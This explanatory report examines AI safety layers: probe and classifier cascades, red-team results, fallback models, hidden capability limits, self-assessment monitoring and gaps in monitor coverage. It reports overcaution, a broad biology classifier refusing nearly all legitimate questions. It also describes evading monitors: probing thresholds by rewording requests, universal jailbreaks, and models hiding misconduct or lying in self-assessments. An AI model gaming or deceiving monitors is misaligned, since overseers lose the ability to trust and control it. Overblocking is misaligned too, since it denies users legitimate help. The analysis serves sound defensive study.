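Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. With a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3, the final score is −0.25, and the answer continues. If the probe logit is 4 instead, the final score is 0.85 and the system refuses, even though the classifier logit alone corresponds to about a 5% chance of harm. The second stage therefore combines both scores, and a very confident probe can outweigh the classifier.

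Including the probe makes sense here because no correction has altered its score. In a layer that steers with the same probe, steering would artificially improve the probe's score, and this formula would include that score in the final decision. The re-check there should use only the classifier's score.

In a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, the system escalated 5.5% of exchanges and would have refused 0.05%. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent 5,500 to the classifier, which cleared about 99% of them, and the system would have refused the other 50. The figures don't show how many of those 50 were harmful. They also don't show how users would have reacted to a refusal, since the system only recorded its verdicts.

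Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The "last generation" has separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The exchange classifier is a single model that reads both together. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller text classifier in front of a larger one, and the production system replaces that smaller classifier with the probe.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
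|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

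In the two-stage cascade, the smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the smaller classifier accounts for 77% of it. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055, the same eightfold saving as in the table.

The two-stage cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 comes from a newer, better-optimised large classifier rather than from the cascade design. The lightweight first check used most of that cascade's compute because it ran on everything. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

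The production system refuses 0.050% of traffic, slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the two-stage cascade (0.036%). That is 120 to 140 more refusals per million exchanges. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. The drop from the last-generation system in the table is about a third. These comparisons are rough because the earlier rates come from the first week after each system's launch, while the production rate comes from a month of shadow deployment with a different model.

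### How firm the robustness figures are

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. Their evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so its developers can measure and repair it. Anthropic offered participants top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for obtaining detailed answers to eight questions related to weapons. A single strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtains answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Language models graded the answers.

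The rates in the table are based on very few vulnerabilities. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that vulnerabilities appear independently and at a constant rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
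| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

A single vulnerability is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so the production system's interval is wide enough to include the measured rates of all three other systems.

Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so the systems need to be compared directly. The last generation and the production system had a combined 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts. If the two were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in the production system's share of the attempts. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier's advantage over the last generation and 11% for the two-stage cascade's. All three figures are above the usual 5% threshold. There is no real evidence of any difference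 among the three newer systems.

The strongest evidence for an improvement comes from pooling the three newer systems, all of which read the request and the answer together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear about 4.5% of the time, and one at least this large in either direction about 7% of the time. This is suggestive evidence for reading the request and answer together, but it can't show whether the probe made the system harder to break.

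These calculations are probably still too generous. One person may submit thousands of attempts while refining a single idea, so the attempts are far from independent. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a newer model may refuse more on its own. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and changed the rewards to favour strategies that worked on more questions. Better-informed participants should find more vulnerabilities, which may have made the later systems look weaker than they are. The new questions could have shifted the results in either direction.

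Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets answers to all eight questions, in 198,000 attempts on the production system. Testers found four in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about one on average and none about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

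The time needed to find a vulnerability doesn't show which system is strongest either. The paper reports that the production system had the longest minimum time of the four, at 30 hours, but that was the only vulnerability found in it. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find.

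In a larger test, with about 300,000 attempts and still only one vulnerability, the production system's advantage over the last generation would have been just about significant. For now, the well-supported result is that the production system needs a small fraction of the last generation's computing. The red-teaming gives no sign that it is easier to break.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that bugs in the surrounding software could defeat the protection, however good the classifiers were. An operator should therefore test the whole path from alarm to refusal, including what happens if the second check is slow or never returns a result. If the system lets the answer continue after a timeout, an overloaded classifier provides no protection.

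### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check identifies the topic. Its system card for GPT-5.5 describes a fast classifier that detects whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the software sends the message to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply a written policy. The reasoner assigns the answer to a threat category, if any applies, and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

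By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was also describing this arrangement for biology and chemistry, and had added classifiers that read the model's activations. A message goes to the reasoner if any topic classifier flags it, which should reduce misses but send more messages to the reasoner, which uses more compute. For higher-risk uses, another activation classifier checks for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If it finds any, the software pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume. GPT-5.6's smallest version, Luna, has the topic filter and the reasoner but not the activation classifiers. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra.

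A topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a topic filter should miss less than a harm detector that uses similarly little compute. But it constantly sends legitimate specialists, such as virologists, to the more compute-intensive check, because all their work is on topic. Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harm from the start, which should spare more of these users, but anything it scores as harmless never reaches the classifier. The better choice depends on how much of the traffic is on topic. A general chatbot can send every biology question to a reasoner without using too much compute, while a laboratory's research assistant would be sending nearly everything.

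OpenAI measured the complete monitor for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult cases:

| Share of harmful cases flagged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If all three rows cover the same cases, they give a rough measure of how much a second check adds. If the prompt and answer checks missed cases independently, the biology monitor would miss 12.3% × 10.3% of cases, or 1.3%, when it used both. It actually missed 5.2%. The cybersecurity monitor would miss 5.1%, but it missed 19.4%, almost as many as when it judged only the answers (20.2%). Checking both the prompt and the answer evidently doesn't remove the need for detectors with different weaknesses.

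The results table gives no false-positive rate, and the card omits the share of traffic that goes to the reasoner. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's monitor is stricter than Anthropic's or was tested on harder cases.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added another monitor for agents that use tools. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions during the work, looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects something severe. The agent does not have to wait before every action, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A slow check can still stop a bad sentence if the text is held in a buffer until the check finishes, but it comes too late if an agent has already deleted a file. An operator may therefore need to pause the agent before irreversible actions even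 when the risk score is low.

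## Handing over to another model or a person

The pharmacy sent its confirmed alarm to a pharmacist, but the operator of a chatbot with millions of users cannot send every such case to a person. Most cases end in a refusal or go to another model, and human reviewers see only the most serious ones.

### Six destinations

The table compares the possible destinations for someone the monitor flags by mistake and for someone who is misusing the model.

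| Destination | Person flagged by mistake | Person misusing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer, but can rephrase | Gets no answer, but learns that this wording fails |
| Pause | Can edit the message or pick another model | Has the same options and learns the same thing |
| Less capable model | Gets an answer, perhaps a worse one | Gets no more help than the weaker model can give |
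| More careful model | Gets an answer, perhaps more slowly | Faces a model that is harder to mislead |
| Human review | Waits, or has a stranger read a private chat | Risks discovery through a pattern across many chats |
| Action on the account | Loses access until an appeal succeeds | Loses access, but may open another account |

Refusals and pauses apply equally to both people. Ending the conversation is only slightly stricter. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, users can't add to a conversation that Claude has ended, but they can edit an earlier message or start a new chat immediately.

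Fallback to a less capable model can hurt attackers more than users flagged by mistake, provided that the dangerous task needs the stronger model's skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rough idea of the difference. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8, Fable's original fallback model, at developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. On the hard problems in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, the gap was smaller, at 46.1 to 40.0. By these measures, an attacker loses a lot from the fallback and a biologist flagged by mistake loses fairly little. A programmer flagged by mistake could lose more, since Fable 5 scored 29.3 on the Diamond set of the programming test FrontierCode and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4.

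This kind of fallback also gives someone seeking to misuse the system nothing new, because anyone can choose Opus directly. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pharmacy. Advising an extra sleeping tablet takes no special skill, and a weaker model is probably more likely to do it, so the pharmacy needs a more careful model or a person.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that trigger a fallback:

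- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware
- much of dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for AI

Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked rather than passed to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for two newer Opus models. The table shows which model takes over in each case.

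| Flagged subject | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Block | Block | Block |

The handover rules depend on the models' abilities. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable and hands many of these questions to Opus 5.

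The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with text that someone else wrote.

Anthropic's apps rerun the blocked request on the Opus model in the same conversation. They show a notice that the model has changed and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus. The user can select Fable again, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback unless the user edits it. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

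Automatic switching is on by default. If a user turns off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", a block pauses the conversation instead. The user can then edit the message and retry it on Fable, or send it unchanged to a weaker model. Turning the setting off would suit someone who needs every answer to come from the same model, such as a researcher comparing models.

Programmers who build Fable into their own software have to turn on the fallback in each request, or a blocked request returns a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how the fallback worked at launch. If a classifier blocked a request before any output, Opus wrote the whole answer. In a streamed answer nothing marked the switch, so the program had to check the usage record at the end to see which model had replied. Users of an outside company's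 app might therefore not know about a fallback that Anthropic's own apps would have announced.

If the block came partway through an answer, the software kept the text already sent, inserted a marker, and had Opus continue from that point. (Anthropic does not normally let customers write the start of an Opus 4.8 answer, but made an exception here.) The user didn't see any text disappear, but anything the classifier caught too late stayed on the screen. Opus might also continue in the same direction as the text that triggered the block. Opus's own safeguards reduce this risk. Starting again from the request would reduce it further, but would replace text on the user's screen.

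If Opus was overloaded, the system refused the request, so a busy fallback model did not weaken the protection. When several agents worked on one task, only the agent that triggered the block moved to Opus, so the finished project could contain work from both models.

### The hidden limits of June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the visible fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's output). Anthropic treated frontier model development differently because it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers whose safeguards might not match their models' risks. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban had little effect on people willing to break it.

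The original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". If a classifier flagged a request about, say, the infrastructure for training large models, Fable would still answer, but the software would make the answer less effective. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors to the hidden states, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to the model. Developers also use these tools to make answers safer. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

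The launch announcement listed the three visible categories but not the hidden one, which appeared only in the system card, a document of more than 300 pages. Researchers noticed it almost immediately, and many were furious. On June 11, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement to the magazine *WIRED*: "We made the wrong tradeoff".

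Anthropic also revised the system card. The current copy omits the original passage, but in it Anthropic acknowledges that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The launch version did not increase signs of distress.

Anthropic had chosen secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score above 0.70, and a prohibited request scores 0.80. If blocks are visible, the person can reword the request until it scores 0.65 and gets through. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.50 to catch reworded versions, but this would also block harmless requests that score between 0.50 and 0.70. If the person can't tell when a request has been blocked, the threshold can stay at 0.70. Anthropic calls the band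 between the two thresholds a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it reversed its decision, it warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

The critics mainly complained that nobody could tell whether the safeguard had caused a poor answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the system card, argues that this harms everyone who worries about being affected. Suppose 3% of requests come from such people, and the safeguard alters the answers to 1 in 100 of those requests and no others. These people would still have reason to doubt the other 99 answers. The commentary concludes that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive.

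Secrecy also makes the safeguard hard to measure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users cannot report false positives they don't know about, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Outsiders could not have checked the 0.03% estimate or noticed if the limits later spread to more subjects. A test of Fable's skill at AI research would have measured the model and the safeguard together. Some safety researchers, whose work can look very similar to model development, hesitated to use Fable at all.

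Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the broader problem of software that works against a model's published principles. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, asks Claude to be open about any way in which it is holding back, but the software around the model undermined that aim without any change to the document. The same technique could make a model less honest on one subject, or only with members of one political party. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use hidden changes of this kind, and that they publish "system specs" covering the whole product as well as the model.

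One reasonable defense, from the commentary on the system card, is that every AI company already uses training to shape its models' answers in ways users cannot see. But a change made in training usually reaches everyone, so outsiders have some chance of finding it, while a change that depends on a classifier can affect very few people and disappear overnight.

Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether secrecy would have worked. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* predicted that a well-funded foreign laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so only ordinary users would be unaware of them. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen Fable's full ability in this field would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with. The essay asks why Anthropic did not also use hidden limits against cyberattacks, if such limits are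 so much harder to probe. One likely reason is that Anthropic already had visible classifiers for that subject and could extend them.

Anthropic's argument about probing is sound, but it covers only the people whose answers change. The visible fallback looks better, even with more false positives, if we also consider the doubts of people whose answers don't change. One commenter got a fallback, probably a false positive, while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought Opus did the work well, and would not have noticed the switch without being told.

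After the reversal, Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* credited the company with a quick correction but described the lost trust as only partly repaired.

Anthropic has since made probing more expensive. At launch, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for these requests if the biology, distillation or model-development classifiers block them. This includes requests blocked by mistake, though Anthropic reports that false positives are rarest in these categories.

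### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

A developer can also keep detection hidden without changing anyone's answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The user sees neither the instruction nor Claude's assessment, which reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason.

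The assessment takes little computing because the model has just processed the conversation and the server still has the results in memory. It adds less than 2% to the conversation's computing, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system. Some separate safety models need nearly a quarter as much computing as the service itself because they have to reread the whole conversation.

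Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. In the first stage, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments using the full safety rules, and Claude learned to reproduce them. The loss excluded the harmful requests and answers in the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for correct verdicts and categories, and for priority scores close to the stronger model's.

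On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't reflect kinds of harm that both models overlook. 凤凰网 mentions a similar limitation in the training, since Claude is unlikely to learn to recognise what its teacher misses.

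A 1% false-positive rate is also far too high for blocking answers or having a person read every flagged conversation. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges, the system would raise 780 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-risk flags in a day.

Grouping helps because false flags are usually scattered. If an ordinary user has 20 conversations and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. Someone with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three. But a security researcher might collect several false flags every day. To prevent this, Anthropic can add a note to the instruction saying that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software.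 Claude then accepts that work and still flags attacks on other targets.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that this method has a model judge a conversation in which someone may just have misled it. A separate moderation model understands less, but the prompt that fooled Claude was not necessarily written to fool the moderation model. The small models' failure to notice their own mistakes in mathematics is another reason for doubt, although nobody had trained them for the task.

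One of Anthropic's tests gives the objection some support. When the company used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. 凤凰网 attributes the small drop to the fact that attackers who see a block can keep rewording the request. Shared blind spots would produce the same result, and the reported figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

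Self-assessment works better as a background check, where the attacker gets no feedback. Detection improves with model size. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. (The 96% probably comes from a different test than Fable 5's 78%.) Claude can also recognise types of misuse missing from its training examples. It still caught more than 80% of fraud after Anthropic removed all the fraud examples.

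The system has also found serious misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case it flagged more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. O'Shei's objection matters little for people who misuse Claude openly and often, much more for a skilled attacker, and most for a model that conceals its own misconduct, since that model could also lie in its assessment. An operator who worries about either of the last two also needs an independent monitor.

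### Human reviewers and action on accounts

Human reviewers need to read the conversation, so someone has to store it. Anthropic requires users of Fable to accept 30 days of data retention. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their conversations, which makes misuse spread over many requests hard to spot. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a public test of one solution, software that flags suspicious patterns while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The test began in November.

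Reviewers can also contact the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from press reports. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported her. She now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

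A human reviewer can consider context that a classifier might miss, but cannot always tell a joke from a plan. Reading these messages more carefully would not have settled what the two people meant. The reviewer has to decide which error is worse, as a developer does when setting a threshold. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for publishing no threshold for calling the police and not explaining who decides, how quickly, or what happens to cases that fall short, though he doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent. Without this information, an outsider cannot estimate the false-alarm rate, and a false alarm at this stage could bring armed officers to someone's door.

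*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying by suspected state-sponsored groups and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Investigating an operation as a whole can reveal a purpose that isn't obvious in any single request, but by then the model may have answered many of the requests.

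Only one of the published cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation. This is only weak evidence that the fallback deterred other misusers, because Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period and Anthropic selected the cases for being notable.

Information about an account can also protect people from false alarms. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" in its safeguards for the Opus models. It also runs verification programmes that let security professionals and life-science organisations apply for less restricted access. This approach helps a virologist at a known institute more than an independent researcher or a student, who may have no organisation to vouch for them.

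### People in crisis

Some alarms concern users who may themselves be in danger. A refusal could leave them without help when they most need it, and a less capable model might respond badly, so it makes sense to hand the conversation to a more careful model or a person.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to mislead. When the switching began later that month, some users objected that they had deliberately picked a different model and received no notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

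The complaint resembled the later one about Fable, but OpenAI intended its hidden switch to improve the answer, whereas Anthropic intended its hidden limits to make it worse. A notice is still useful in a crisis, because an abrupt change of tone can feel like rejection to someone who doesn't know the reason. The notice has to be tactful, since a message like "our system has flagged you" could itself do harm.

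A newer or more capable model may not be more careful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own chat app. An operator should test the receiving model on such conversations, including ones that another model has already started.

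OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025 for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If the software detected possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers would look at the case. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent had opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false but considered that better than staying silent. GPT-5-thinking is now several generations old, so these announcements describe the system at launch and may not match the current one.

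How much harm a false alert does depends heavily on the family. Many parents would respond with a worried conversation, but an alert could put a teenager in more danger if the distress comes from abuse at home. Human review before the alert helps because a reviewer can look for signs of abuse in the teenager's conversation with the model, and might decide that contacting a crisis line is safer than alerting the parent.

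## How reliable the layers have been in deployed models

A safety layer in a deployed model can fail because the monitor misclassifies a request, because it doesn't run on some of the traffic, or because the response to its alarm is too slow or too weak. Classifier tests usually measure only misclassification. Most of the public evidence on all three kinds of failure comes from Anthropic, partly because it has disclosed more than its competitors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's long list of failures therefore doesn't mean that its layers are less reliable than anyone else's.

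### Fable 5's biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately used a very broad classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's tests had found Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad classifier frustrated people with biology questions but let everyone else use the model.

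Dual-use work makes it hard to build a narrower classifier. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can describe a dangerous task as this kind of research.

Both testers and users noticed the false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the model-testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task.

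In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained one. Staff first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules about which content to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then built new training data from the revised rules. Unlike the old classifier, which worked much like a topic filter, the new one has to allow a question about a blood test but block one about altering a virus, so it needs training examples of both harmless and harmful requests.

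In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Users should notice the difference mainly with questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and health professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Dual-use requests still trigger fallbacks, so professional biologists and drug developers can't use Fable for their research.

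The 85% figure does not show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. In an invented example, the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to the weaker model, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were ones the rules are meant to stop. An 85% drop leaves 150 fallbacks, which could include all 100 of those requests or only some of them.

| | Old classifier | New classifier, no extra misses | New classifier, 40 extra misses |
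|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests sent to the weaker model | 900 | 50 | 90 |
| Restricted requests sent to the weaker model | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Restricted requests that Fable answers | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Users would see the same improvement in both cases. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once, and may have done so here, but Anthropic's announcement gives no miss rate for either classifier. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new one "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Separate miss rates for clearly harmful and dual-use requests would be much more informative, since missing a clearly harmful request is far worse.

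Anthropic has published figures on both kinds of error for a different monitor, which looks for misconduct by AI agents inside the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true alarms.

A miss rate on ordinary requests would also be a poor guide to how often skilled attackers succeed. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's production cascade, but such results depend on who does the testing. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's account that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

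### Traffic that the classifiers never checked

A classifier can only catch harmful exchanges in the traffic it runs on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap in coverage on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic, which came to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

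The cause was a single software setting, intended for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

Safeguards controlled by the same setting can fail together. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page that collects versions of the company's safety policy, includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of defence: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. On the contractor platforms, one flag disabled the real-time classifiers and kept their findings from anyone who might have reviewed them.

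The plan allowed weaker safeguards for some partners if Anthropic vetted them first. Outside vendors vetted the contractors instead, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have been hired by one.

Published accounts of the report don't include what led Anthropic to discover the gap. Anthropic could have found it much sooner by counting refusals. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, or 10,000 every 36 minutes. If the classifiers had refused 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's cascade would on ordinary traffic, the chance of no refusals in 10,000 exchanges would be 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7%. The 2025 classifiers may have had a different refusal rate, but an automatic warning about any route with no refusals would almost certainly have exposed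 the problem within days.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog post about the disclosures, recommends similar checks. An operator can regularly send known violations through the system to confirm that the classifier stops them, compare records of what enters and leaves the system, and keep the log running when someone turns the blocking off. The post also reports that models have sometimes hidden misconduct from monitors in tests, which is another reason to check that a monitor works.

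### The review of the contractors' conversations

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to obtain harmful answers.

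Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse but judged a handful of conversations potentially dual-use.

How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet's recall. If Sonnet catches half of all harmful conversations, it has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of missing five out of five. If it catches only one in ten, because the people involved disguised their purpose, that chance is 59%. Sonnet also read only the human side of each conversation, so it could easily miss a harmless-looking question that led to a dangerous answer.

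Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Like OpenAI, it expects that building a weapon would take repeated help. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is the greater danger, but objects that someone with one obstacle left might need only one good answer. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for beginners, who need help with everything, than for experts stuck on a single step.

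The discovery also led Anthropic to change a published risk rating. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the risk as very low but "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the February risk as low. The correction applies to chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's August report also raises the risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for a separate reason, a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

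Anthropic now thinks it likelier that it has other, similar gaps it doesn't know about. Several smaller failures support that view:

- In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software direct access to the models. For about two weeks, the key could reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.
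- A filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data was misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.
- A bug weakened one of Fable 5's defences against distillation on one product for a few days after launch.

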